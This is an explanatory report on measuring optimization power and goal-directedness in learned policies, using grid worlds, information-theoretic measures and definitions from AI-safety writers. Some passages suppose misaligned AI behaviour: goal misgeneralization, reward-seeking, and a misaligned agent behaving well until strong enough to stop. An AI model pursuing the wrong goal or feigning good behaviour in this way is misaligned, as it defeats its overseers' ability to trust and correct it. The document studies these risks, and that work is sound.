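# Measuring optimization power and robust goal pursuit in learned policies

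## Policies, goals and the quantities used to measure them

A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, that gives an action for each situation. A thermostat has one (heat on below 19 degrees, off above 21), and so does a chess program. A learned policy is produced by training rather than written by a person. It is encoded in the numerical weights of a neural network, and people can't simply read the rule from those weights. Researchers who measure optimization in learned policies try to quantify how strongly a policy steers events toward some outcome, and how reliably it does so from different starting points or after a disturbance.

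Most of the interest comes from AI safety. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call goal-directedness (roughly, how well the pursuit of a goal explains what a system does) a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI, and they want a measure of it for dangerous-capability evaluations and for governance. The reasoning is that a system that stays competent in unfamiliar conditions and uses that competence to pursue the wrong outcome is much worse than one that simply stops working there.

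### A small grid world

An agent moves on a three-by-three board of nine squares. It starts in the bottom left corner, and the goal is the top right square. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. These four moves are its actions. The state is the condition of the environment at a given moment. Here that is the square the agent occupies, so there are nine states.

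We can now add a reward, say 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, and a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 on the fourth move counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, so quicker routes score higher. The states, actions, rule for what each action does, rewards and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for what happens next. For example, how the agent got to the centre square makes no difference to where "up" will take it. The rule for what actions do can involve chance. MacDermott and colleagues ran experiments on a four-by-ten grid where, with probability 0.3, wind carried the agent one square further up than its action alone would have.

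A policy for the board assigns each square a probability for each of the four moves. Policy A, for example, is "go right if you can, otherwise go up". Another policy picks each move with probability 1/4 on every square. Running a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that follow. Starting from the bottom left, policy A moves right twice, then up twice, and reaches the goal.

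The same description fits much messier systems than a nine-square board. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text drawing of a grid between 7 and 15 squares wide and had it choose one move at a time. Nobody can write out that policy as a table in advance, so the researchers estimated it by running the model ten times on each grid and counting how often it chose each action in each square.

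### What training settles and what it leaves open

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to produce a policy from rewards. In its common form, the network starts out acting more or less at random. The training program runs the network, collects the rewards, and adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more probable in similar situations. It repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody writes a goal into the network. The training program uses the reward to change the weights, and once training ends the policy can run without a reward signal.

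Suppose the goal square sat in the top right corner in every training run, and suppose it was also the only green square on the board. Then "go to the goal square", "go to the top right corner" and "go to the green square" all earn exactly the same reward. Reward cannot separate them. Which one the network ends up with depends on other things, such as which of them the network learns most easily, and the difference stays invisible until someone moves the goal or repaints it. (Competent pursuit of the wrong one under new conditions goes by the name of goal misgeneralization.)

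Researchers disagree about whether the policy might pursue the reward itself. One view is that this is unusual, because training strengthens whatever computations came before the reward, and those were mostly about squares and walls. The opposing view is that reward really is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, attributes this view to the writer Gwern. Distinguishing the algorithm from the policy resolves part of the disagreement. The algorithm changes weights in a direction that raises reward, more or less by construction, but whether the trained policy steers toward reward is an empirical question. This question is harder to settle by argument alone for language models, because they have absorbed plenty of text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, and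 training could strengthen whatever use they make of it.

A high training reward is evidence that the policy did well in the situations that training contained, but it is poor evidence of what the policy steers toward or how far it would go in pursuit of that elsewhere. A success rate has the same weakness, and one of Arghal and colleagues' experiments shows what it can miss. They put a locked door in the model's way and a key on the board, and the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in 100% of runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs. However, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key.

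These results are not enough to conclude that the model "wants" keys. It may have misjudged what the key was for, and the results come from one fairly small model on one kind of puzzle. Arghal and colleagues stress two reasons for caution with evidence from behaviour alone. An agent that fails may have the goal but lack the ability, and an agent with a bad goal may behave well as long as doing so serves that goal.

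### Three questions that "optimization" runs together

Dovetail's *Optimization*, a guide to terms from a group working on the theory of agents, describes optimization as steering the future into a smaller region of the possible states, but notes that researchers define it differently, both formally and intuitively. The word covers at least three questions, and the nine-square board is big enough to show how they differ.

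Most measures of optimization power are based on how improbable it would be, by default, to do as well as the policy did. Policy A gets from the bottom left to the top right in four steps every time. An agent that moves at random for four steps has 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 equally likely sequences of moves. Only 6 of these, or about 2.3%, take it to the top right, because it needs two moves right and two moves up, in any order.

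We can also count the starting states from which a policy reaches the result. Policy B goes right along the bottom row, up the right-hand column, and left everywhere else. From the bottom left corner, it makes the same four moves as policy A, so any score computed from that run alone is the same for both. Policy A also reaches the top right from all eight of the other squares, while policy B reaches it from only four of them and gets permanently stuck against the left wall from the rest. A system can also reach a result from many starting states without that result being improbable. A ball that rolls into a valley reaches the bottom from almost anywhere on the slopes, but this outcome is not improbable if the default is what balls do when nobody interferes.

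Two policies can behave identically while the goal stays in one place, yet be steering toward different things. Suppose policy C reads the goal's position off the board and walks to it, going right and then up, or making whatever moves a new position requires. While the goal stays in the top right, A and C follow the same trajectories from the same starting states with the same probabilities. If the goal moves to the top left, C goes there, while A still goes to the top right. Specifying the probabilities or starting states more precisely would not have revealed this difference.

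Dovetail's list of measures similarly separates bits (for improbability), robustness, and retargetability, which is how readily the same system can turn to a different target. Dovetail reserves "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. From here on, this report uses the term in its more common sense, as a total that is not divided by time.

The question about the target is the hardest of the three, and some doubt that it has an answer. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines attempts to infer goals from behaviour and to find them in a model's internal states, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The underlying difficulty is that any policy that always does the same thing in the same state is a perfect optimizer of some goal, if only the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott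 and colleagues accept this and restrict which goals count, for instance to goals about the state of the world and not about the agent's own moves. That seems reasonable, but it makes any finding that a policy is "strongly goal-directed" relative to the measurer's choice of which goals to count. The other two questions also require choices, about what "by default" means and which starting states to try, but once people agree on those, the questions can be answered by counting.

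### Preference orderings and utility functions

To judge whether a policy did well, we need to know which outcomes are better. The least demanding way to specify this is a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worst to best but does not include the size of the gaps between them. In the windy grid of MacDermott and colleagues, which has a cliff along one edge, a natural ordering from worst to best is cliff, open ground, goal.

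A utility function gives each outcome a number, and these numbers determine how gambles compare as well as how outcomes rank. The ranking of outcomes alone does not determine how much risk an agent will accept. If we treat the rewards from that grid as utilities, the cliff is worth −10, open ground −1 and the goal +10. A gamble that reaches the goal with probability p and the cliff otherwise is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), which equals the utility of staying safely on open ground when p is 0.45. If open ground were worth +9 instead, the outcomes would rank the same, but p would have to be 0.95.

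The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* explains that a utility function is unique only once someone has picked a unit and a zero, much as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Doubling all three of the original numbers and adding 5 gives −15, 3 and 25, but the break-even chance is still 0.45 and no choice between gambles changes. "This policy gained 40 units of utility" therefore means nothing by itself, since a change of unit can turn the 40 into 4 or 4,000. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues require a measure of goal-directedness to stay the same when someone shifts or rescales the utility function, which is a good test for any proposal in this area.

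### Bits, nats, entropy and KL divergence

The remaining tools are about probability. A probability distribution assigns each possible outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The random agent's distribution over its next move assigns 1/4 to each of the four moves.

The probabilities of independent events multiply, so people take logarithms to turn the products into sums, which are easier to handle. The surprise of an event with probability p is −log p. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so an event of probability 1/8 carries 3 bits, since 8 = 2³. If an independent event of probability 1/4 (2 bits) happens as well, the pair has probability 1/32, or 5 bits. With natural logarithms (base e) the unit is the nat. One nat is about 1.44 bits and one bit is about 0.69 nats, so the event of probability 1/8 carries about 2.08 nats. The choice of unit only changes the scale,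 but papers differ in which they use, so a figure of 0.69 in one paper and 1 in another may be the same result, given in nats in the first and bits in the second.

Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution, the sum of −p log p over the outcomes. The random agent's next move has an entropy of 2 bits, and the next move of an agent that always goes right has an entropy of 0. MacDermott and colleagues give an intermediate example, a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and runs toward it with probability 0.8. The entropy of that choice is 0.72 bits, or 0.50 nats, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss.

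Low entropy is only sometimes a sign of purpose. Arghal and colleagues found that their language model's moves had higher entropy and were less often optimal on grids that were larger or had more walls. But an agent that always walks into the same wall also has an entropy of 0.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum, over outcomes, of P's probability times log(P's probability / Q's probability). This is the average extra surprise for someone who expects Q when the truth is P. If P is the mouse's distribution, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and Q is a coin toss, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence of P from Q is 0.8 × log(1.6) + 0.2 × log(0.4), or 0.28 bits. If the forecaster instead expects the mouse's distribution and the truth is the coin toss, the divergence is 0.32 bits.

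KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because its value depends on the order of the two distributions. It is infinite if one distribution, used to predict moves drawn from the other, gives probability 0 to a move that can occur. An optimal policy on a grid gives every wasteful move probability 0, so a single wasteful move by a real agent is enough to make the divergence infinite. Arghal and colleagues compared their model with the optimal policy using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that stays finite because it measures each distribution against the average of the two.

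## Choosing what counts as optimization

Measuring how strongly a policy optimizes requires first deciding what counts as optimization. The field has no accepted formal definition, according to *Defining optimization*, another page by Dovetail, and four concepts are in use. They define optimization by an unlikely result, by how a system moves over time, by what helps an observer predict the system, or by the computation inside it. The same system can be a strong optimizer under one concept and not an optimizer under another.

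### Unlikely results

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed in 2008 that optimization can be recognized by its results, when part of the world ends up in a state that ranks high in some agent's preference ordering and was unlikely to arise by default. LessWrong's page on optimization, which Yudkowsky revised in May 2026, still measures it by how surprising the result would be if no optimization were going on. The calculation requires a preference ordering and a default distribution, and gives a figure in bits that doesn't depend on the policy's internal workings or the route it takes. For policy A on the nine-square board, the calculation compares its certain success with the 2.3% success rate of random moves.

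### Movement toward a target

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way.

His first example is a short program that computes the square root of 2. It starts from a guess x and repeatedly moves x down the slope of (x² − 2)², which is lowest when x² = 2. Each step subtracts 0.001 times the slope, 4x(x² − 2). At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004, and the guesses gradually rise to 1.41421356. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next guess is 2.916, and the program gradually returns to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote a variable like this.

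The target here is a single number, and the perturbation is the overwriting. The basin is smaller than the one Flint gives, which is every number the computer can represent. Even for a few lines of code, a basin should be measured rather than assumed. From −1, the program goes to the other root, −1.414. From 0, it never moves, because the slope there is 0. From 30, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the guesses diverge.

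On the nine-square board, policy A's basin contains all nine squares and policy B's contains five, including the goal. If something pushes the agent from the bottom middle square to the centre, it still reaches the goal under A, but under B it moves to the left wall and stays there.

Flint draws no line between an agent and its environment. The whole system moves toward the target, such as a team of builders together with their bricks, or a tree together with its soil and air. Duality is his term for the degree to which a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A tree does not divide this way, but a robot moving a vase does. The robot copes well when someone shifts the vase, but a tiny change to its memory can disable it or give it a different target.

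A learned policy's basin therefore depends on both the network and the environment. If we put a wall above the bottom right square, policy A gets stuck there whenever it starts on the bottom row, and its basin shrinks from nine squares to six, even though the policy has not changed.

### Prediction

Someone playing a strong chess program can't predict its next move but can be confident that it will win. The player predicts the win by treating the program as if it had beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. On this view, a system is an optimizer to the extent that assuming it has a goal helps someone predict what it will do.

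Philosophers disagree about how much such a prediction reveals about the system itself. In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. Realists think that whether a person has a belief is an objective fact about their insides, like whether they have a virus. Interpretationists think it is more like whether a person has style or talent. Applied to goals, realism implies that good predictions are evidence of something in the network. Under interpretationism, a score for goal-directedness is partly about the observer, and someone who could compute every move from the weights would gain nothing by supposing a goal.

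Dennett makes a point related to basins and perturbations, which is that the patterns we describe in terms of beliefs and desires absorb physical perturbations that might as well be random. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter test of when talk of goals is worthwhile. An animal seeks food in many ways, set off by different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours, whereas "it wants food" does.

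### Search inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by what it computes. A system is an optimizer if it searches through candidates, such as plans or outputs, for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. The paper calls a trained network that does this a mesa-optimizer and calls its objective a mesa-objective. TreeQN, for example, is a reinforcement learning agent designed to search a tree of possible futures as part of evaluating its actions.

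The mesa-objective need not match the reward used in training. It also differs from what Hubinger and colleagues call the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. For example, a brick has the trivial behavioural objective of behaving like a brick, but it has no mesa-objective.

To apply this concept, a researcher has to find the search and the objective inside the network, which is much harder than watching what the network does. This is easier for some agents than for others. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared agents that plan explicitly, agents that plan implicitly and agents that don't plan, and tried to forecast their actions from internal evidence such as plans or neuron activations. A researcher can read an explicit plan but has to interpret activations, and one who finds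 no search in them may have missed it.

### Five hard cases

| Case | Unlikely result | Movement toward a target | Prediction | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rolling into a valley | Only if the default is a random position | Yes, weakly | No | No |
| Bottle cap | Yes, if the default is no cap | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes, if the default is no heating | Yes | Barely | No |
| Perfect checkers program | Yes, against random moves | Yes | Yes | Depends on the program |
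| Trained policy without search | Yes, against random moves | Yes, within its basin | Depends on how complicated its behaviour is | No |

Flint counts the ball rolling downhill as a weak optimizing system. It recovers from a nudge but not from a barrier across the slope, and adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers would make the system stronger. The ball qualifies less well if the test is whether treating it as an optimizer helps predict its behaviour. According to LessWrong's page, a ball on a complicated mountain gets stuck in pits, so it is better to predict its path from the local slope than to suppose that it is trying to reach the bottom. *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly says that amoebas and thermostats show "wantlike" behaviour but rocks don't.

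Daniel Filan raised the bottle cap in 2018 as a problem for definitions based on results. The cap makes water much more likely to stay in the bottle, yet nobody thinks the cap is optimizing. Flint excludes it because the target is no smaller than the basin. Water inside the bottle stays there, but a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. Hubinger and colleagues identify the optimizer as the person who designed the cap. This suggests that the result concept is partly defensible, because it correctly detects optimization somewhere in the cap's history and goes wrong only when someone credits that optimization to the cap.

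Filan's other example was his liver. He would earn much less without it, but it is odd to say that the liver optimizes his bank balance. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking whether the liver is the optimizer is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. This avoids calling the liver an optimizer, but it does little to help measure how much one network contributed to a result.

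Comparing the world with and without a system can also miss real optimizers, as Filan argues in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. For example, suppose a robot keeps a room tidy while a second robot stands by to take over if the first one fails. Removing the first robot would leave the room just as tidy, even though that robot does all the tidying.

A thermostat easily counts as an optimizer if optimization means movement toward a target state. It brings the room to 19 degrees from a wide range of temperatures, and does so again after someone opens a window. Attributing a goal to it adds little, however, because one switch and one sensor already explain everything it does. It may represent its target explicitly, as the number on the dial, but it doesn't search for ways to reach that temperature.

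With checkers, the verdict can depend entirely on mechanism. Suppose one perfect program looks ahead from each position, and another looks up the same move in an enormous table that someone filled in beforehand. They never differ in play, so the first three concepts give them the same verdict, but only the first program searches. (Even "perfect" doesn't guarantee a high figure by result. Perfect play on both sides ends in a draw, so a draw is no surprise if the default is another perfect player.)

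A trained policy without search resembles the table, and this case matters most here. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red, which later goes to red objects when the doors are blue. They use it to illustrate a mismatched mesa-objective, but a policy that had merely learned to move toward red, without searching, would do the same. They assume that search provides enough structure to expect a coherent objective, though they concede in a footnote that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient. Someone worried about competent pursuit of the wrong outcome therefore has reason to leave search out of the definition. Search still matters in new situations, because it can find good moves for positions that nobody entered in the table, where the table has none.

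### Objections to the movement definition

Flint's definition requires the target set to be small relative to the basin, but it doesn't include a way to compare their sizes. We can count squares on the board, but in general the count depends on how we describe the system. Suppose a ball can start in any of 100 positions and always ends in the same one. If we add to the description ten on/off switches that have nothing to do with the ball and always reset to "off", the system goes from 100 × 1,024 = 102,400 starting states to one, and looks about a thousand times stronger.

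We could insist on real physical configurations, as Flint does when he describes a computer by its atoms rather than by the value of one variable. This rules out invented switches, but real systems have plenty of irrelevant parts too. A better reply is to weight each state by how likely it would be by default, so that "small" means "improbable". But the movement concept then needs the same choice of default as the result concept. I think anyone who wants a number has to make that choice.

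The second law of thermodynamics raises a related problem: closed systems drift toward maximum entropy, so the whole universe might count as optimizing for disorder. Flint answers that disordered states make up nearly all possible states, so the target is hardly smaller than the basin and the universe is at best an extremely weak optimizing system. He also notes that trees and houses eventually decay, and suggests handling this by assuming an outside power source or setting a time limit.

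The answer about disorder depends on describing the universe atom by atom. A metal bar that is hot at one end eventually reaches an even temperature. This is a small target among the possible temperature profiles, but it covers the vast majority of states if we count the motions of the bar's atoms. The ball raises the same problem. Friction turns its energy into heat, and in a sealed valley with fixed total energy, more atomic arrangements have the ball at rest at the bottom than high on the slope. To say that the ball optimizes and the universe doesn't, we have to describe the ball coarsely and the universe finely. The choice of description causes little trouble in a grid world, where a programmer has already fixed the list of states, but it matters for an agent acting on the open internet.

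A test that excludes the bottle cap can also exclude systems that should count as optimizers. Consider a guard who keeps intruders away from a vase but could not repair it. If the target is "the vase is intact", it is the same size as the basin, and the guard fails the test just as the cap does. The guard passes with a narrower target, "the vase is intact and no intruder is near", by restoring that state whenever someone approaches. But the measurer had to know what the guard was doing to choose this target.

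A review published alongside Flint's essay also objects that the clause about perturbations is redundant, because a system pushed to another point in its basin will reach the target anyway. This is right if the state includes everything that can change. But if the state is only the agent's square, adding a wall does not change the starting state, so tests with added walls give information that the basin does not.

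The reviewer also objects that the definition treats a state as either inside the target set or outside it, when outcomes usually come in degrees. Flint's own example of a person making money has this problem, since there is no highest bank balance. A preference ordering, with a separate basin for each level of success, would fix it.

The most serious complaint is that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that feature, the definition puts AI in the same class as bacteria and runaway global warming, though they are dangerous in very different ways. Flint treats agents as a narrower class than optimizing systems, but the reviewer finds no account of what separates the two. Policies A and C on the board illustrate a little of the difference. Policy C can succeed wherever someone puts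 the goal, while policy A handles only one goal position, however broad its basin.

### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of process that are both called "optimizers". In selection, a process can produce a candidate, evaluate it, and try again, and only the final choice matters. Training a network works roughly like this. In control, there is only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, gets partial feedback as it flies, and every turn changes what it can do next.

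The difference between selection and control affects how objectively optimization can be measured. A selection process comes with a list of candidates and a way to score them, so a researcher can compare its choice with a random candidate. A controller takes only one path, so the researcher has to decide what else might have happened and what an unoptimized version would have done, and may also have to infer the utility function. A trained policy acting in its environment is a controller, even though a selection process produced it.

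A chess program is both a controller and a selector, because it controls the course of a game and selects each move by searching. Its score as a controller depends on the games it wins, and its score as a selector on how good its choices are according to its own model of the game, so a program with a bad model can search very well and still lose. Hubinger and co-authors left control out of their definition. Demski says this choice is not obviously right, though he does not claim that there is one true distinction they missed. Plants and some guided missiles achieve complicated results without search. A controller of this kind could be severely misaligned, but it could not explicitly plan to behave well until it was strong enough to stop doing so.

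Demski doesn't manage to draw an exact boundary between selection and control. He considers saying that only the end result matters in selection, while each result along the way matters in control, but natural selection works through living organisms and still seems like selection. He suspects that these are two ways of analysing a system more than two types of system, and says he remains somewhat confused. *Optimisation* (2026) makes a related distinction between behaviour guided by predictions of an outcome and behaviour selected because it achieves the outcome. The terms are easy to mix up because a network that follows a fixed rule can be the product of selection without selecting anything when it acts.

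### Empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues (2005) introduced a measure of a different quantity, empowerment, which is how much an agent could affect, whatever it actually does. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than an empty one because it can bring about more outcomes.

The definition of empowerment uses mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a sequence of n actions A and the observation O that follows the last action, empowerment is the maximum of their mutual information, I(A; O), over all probability distributions on action sequences. A later version by Capdepuy (2011) lets the agent respond to observations as it acts and counts the influence of its actions on each observation in turn, but it still takes a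 maximum, this time over possible agents. Abel and colleagues show that the same kind of quantity, with the roles of agent and environment swapped, measures how much the environment can influence the agent, which they call plasticity.

Moves on the nine-square board involve no chance, so if the agent observes which square it is on, its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of squares it can reach. With one move from the centre it can reach four squares, which gives 2 bits. From a corner, two of the four moves hit a wall and leave the agent in place, so there are three outcomes and 1.58 bits. With two moves it can reach all nine squares from the centre (3.17 bits) and six from a corner (2.58 bits).

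These figures would be the same for policy A and for a policy that walks into the nearest wall forever. Taking the maximum replaces the policy's own choices with the most influential ones, so empowerment measures how much control is available, not how a particular policy uses it. Using the policy's own choices instead doesn't help. Policy A always makes the same moves from a given square, so learning its moves tells us nothing new about where it will end up. The mutual information is therefore 0 bits, lower than for a policy that moves at random, even though policy A reaches the goal every time.

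## Counting bits of optimization against a default

Of the four concepts, optimization as an unlikely result is the easiest to turn into a number. Yudkowsky gave a formula in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). In the simplest case, the default distribution treats every outcome as equally likely. If a system achieves outcome x, its optimization power in bits is

−log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x, by default)

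The probability covers every outcome that ranks as high as x or higher, because x alone is nearly always improbable. Any particular string of 30 coin tosses, for example, has a chance of about one in a billion, so getting that string is impressive only if few others would have ranked as high. The logarithm keeps the figures manageable, since these probabilities soon become tiny. Yudkowsky points out that someone rearranging the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

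Suppose a building has eight rooms, ranked from best to worst, and by default an agent ends up in each with probability 1/8. Reaching the best room counts as 3 bits of optimization. The default chance of reaching the second best room or better is 2/8, so reaching the second best counts as 2 bits, as in the example in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023). The other six rooms, in order, count as 1.42, 1, 0.68, 0.42, 0.19 and 0 bits. The worst room gets 0 because every room is at least as good.

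The score depends on how the rooms rank, not on how much better one is than the next. The best room scores 1 bit more than the second best, whether it is a palace or just slightly warmer. The score also depends heavily on the number of rooms. No agent can score more than 3 bits with eight rooms, but reaching the best of 1,024 equally likely rooms is worth 10 bits. If someone locks the best of the eight rooms, even a perfect agent can only score 2 bits. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made this point with games, which range from fair roulette, where skill makes no difference, through blackjack to chess and Go.

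The measurer also has to choose the preference ordering before looking at the outcome, or else count the bits needed to specify it afterwards. Otherwise anyone could look at the 30 coin tosses, claim that some mind wanted exactly that string, and credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky's safeguard is that describing what the mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the total description of what happened. Specifying the string as a goal takes about 30 bits, as many as reporting the tosses, so supposing a mind doesn't shorten the description.

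### Averaging over starting states

The formula scores a single outcome, but a policy may end in different rooms on different runs. One solution is to average the bits over the outcomes and starting states.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely starting states, all with the same default, and three policies unrelated to those on the nine-square board. Policy A always ends in the best room, so it averages 3 bits. Policy C always ends in the second-best room, so it averages 2 bits. Policy B reaches the best room from 50 of the starting states and leaves the default in place from the other 50.

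The default's score is the average of the bits for the eight rooms, which is 1.09, so B gets (3 + 1.09)/2, or about 2.04 bits. The default scores more than 0 because chance sometimes leads to good rooms and no room has a negative score. An average of about 1 bit is therefore not a sign of optimization. If the ranking had many more levels, all equally likely, the default's average would approach 1.44 bits, which is one nat.

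Policy B averages slightly more bits than policy C, even though B ends in the worst room one time in 16 and C never does. Whether B is the stronger optimizer depends on how we compare a gamble on the best room with a guarantee of the second best, and that comparison requires a utility function. Averaging bits uses the bits themselves as utilities. Someone with a different utility function could prefer C without making a mistake.

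A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay proposed this kind of average to address a different problem. Suppose a machine always solves a mechanical puzzle that has eight possible states, leaving it in the best one. The first solution is worth 3 bits. If the machine then solves a second scrambled puzzle, the two solutions together are worth 6 bits, but the machine doesn't seem twice as powerful. The commenter suggested using the total to measure the optimization exerted and the expected bits per attempt to measure power.

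We have to estimate this expectation from samples, which can mislead. In the commenter's example, a second machine leaves the puzzle in the best state once and the second best state twice, for an average of 7/3 bits. If it actually reaches the best state 99.99% of the time, its true average is almost exactly 3 bits, and the three attempts were unlucky.

### How rare is a policy this good?

We can also treat the whole policy as the outcome, and ask how likely a policy drawn at random would be to do at least as well. Yudkowsky mentions this possibility for plans, which he would score by how improbably high their expected utility is among all possible plans. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel define a version for agents in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021). Leaving out the parts that locate an agent inside a physical universe, their formula for a policy π is

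g(π) = −log P(a policy drawn from ξ has an expected loss no higher than π's)

Here ξ is the reference distribution over policies, and a loss is a utility with the sign reversed. The expectation is over possible worlds, weighted by how plausible each is. We use base-2 logarithms, so g is in bits.

Suppose that ξ picks one of the eight rooms uniformly and independently for each of the 100 starting states. There are 8¹⁰⁰, or 2³⁰⁰, equally likely policies, and only one of them matches policy A. That gives A 300 bits, 100 times its average of 3, because the choices are independent and their bits add up.

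The answer for B and C depends on the utility function, as this table shows with two examples. The first gives equal value to each step up the ranking, and the second gives value only to the best room.

| Policy | Average bits | Rarity, equal steps | Rarity, only the best room counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 300 bits | 300 bits |
| B | 2.04 | about 49 bits | about 84 bits |
| C | 2 | about 105 bits | 0 bits |
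| Default | 1.09 | about 1 bit | about 1 bit |

With equal steps, C is far ahead of B, because very few random policies achieve an average rank of second best or better. If only the best room counts, C is worthless and every policy does at least as well. B and C nearly tie in the average column, but this measure shows that how they compare depends on how the rooms are valued.

### Giving simple policies more weight

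The figure of 300 bits depends on the assumption that a policy's room is chosen separately for each starting state. Nobody would write a program for this building that way, and training a neural network doesn't work that way either. The short rule "always go to the best room" covers all 100 starting states.

Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior for ξ, a distribution that gives more weight to policies with short programs. Suppose each extra bit of program length halves a program's weight, and "always go to the best room" takes 20 bits to write in the chosen programming language. The chance of drawing A is then at least about 2⁻²⁰, so A scores at most about 20 bits. The same limit applies to B and C, since A does at least as well as either of them.

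In general, a policy can't score much more than the length of its shortest program, because drawing that program counts as doing at least as well as the policy. A policy therefore scores high only if it does well and no short program does as well.

The difference between 300 bits and 20 resembles a point Yudkowsky makes about the chess computer Deep Blue. If we count each game separately, Deep Blue optimizes afresh every time it plays, whereas its programmers did their work once. But people tend to judge all of its games together as no more impressive than writing the program. Either way of counting is legitimate, as long as the systems being compared are counted the same way.

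So far the utility function has been given. Kosoy's fuller proposal, goal-directed intelligence, lets the measurer look for whichever goal and beliefs fit the policy best, and charges for them. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is some utility function U and some set of beliefs such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D + g

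K is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given object. D is the KL divergence of a standard, simplicity-weighted set of beliefs from the beliefs attributed to the policy, which penalizes peculiar beliefs. The remainder, g, is how many more bits it takes to specify a policy this good than to specify the goal it is good at achieving.

As we saw earlier, any policy is optimal for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Describing that goal takes about as many bits as describing the policy, so g is close to 0. Yudkowsky counts bits the same way when he objects to the mind that wanted one particular string of coin tosses. Policy A also scores low, because its rule is only 20 bits long and some of those bits specify which room is best, which the utility function must also specify.

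However, a measure based on program length alone must give a low score to some strong optimizers. A short program can search through every possible plan and pick the best, and given unlimited time it will perform very well in many worlds. A comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of Kosoy's research programme, raises this as a possible drawback of a later measure of agency from the same programme, because explicit optimization algorithms are simple and some very agentic programs may therefore get relatively low scores.

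Kosoy's bounded version of goal-directed intelligence also penalizes computation. It takes a weighted sum of the program's length, the logarithms of the time needed to prepare the policy and to run it, and the memory needed for both. Because of the logarithms, a brute-force search over n bits adds about as much to the sum as writing those n bits into the program. An exhaustive search therefore no longer counts as a simple alternative to a policy that plays well quickly, and a good chess player can score highly even though the rules of chess are short. The scores still depend on the weights, which the measurer chooses.

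### What would have happened otherwise

Every figure so far has relied on a default we stipulated. On the nine-square board, we can compare several defaults for one run, in which the agent goes from the bottom left to the top right in four moves.

If the default is to take no action, the agent stays in the corner, so the default probability of success is 0 and the run scores infinitely many bits. If the default is four random moves, the chance of success is 6 in 256 and the run scores 5.4 bits. The score is 0 if the default is a reference agent that already knows the way, or the expectation of an observer who has read the policy.

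Taking no action is the most natural default for measuring what difference a policy makes, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives it as one interpretation of the default, alongside taking some default action. To avoid infinite scores, the measurer has to give every outcome some small probability. Suppose a robot tidies a room that we think would have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it. The robot scores 11 bits. If we had put the chance at one in a million, it would have scored about 20. Almost nobody has enough experience to tell these two probabilities apart, yet the second nearly doubles the score.

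Random action is an easier default to compute, but the result depends on the time limit. A random agent that stops on reaching the goal will get there eventually, so the four-move run scores fewer bits as we give the random agent more time. Random action can also be too weak a default. A language model scored against random strings of text would get a high figure just for writing grammatical sentences, even if it didn't steer anything toward a goal.

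A reference agent could be an untrained network, last year's model or a person. Yudkowsky argues that people use themselves as the reference without noticing. A solution we find easily seems probable to us, so we give a machine little credit for an equally good one, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard. He thinks this explains many of the claims that AI has made no progress, since a program that misses what seems obvious to us looks worse than random, and therefore stupid. Naming the reference agent alongside the score would remedy this.

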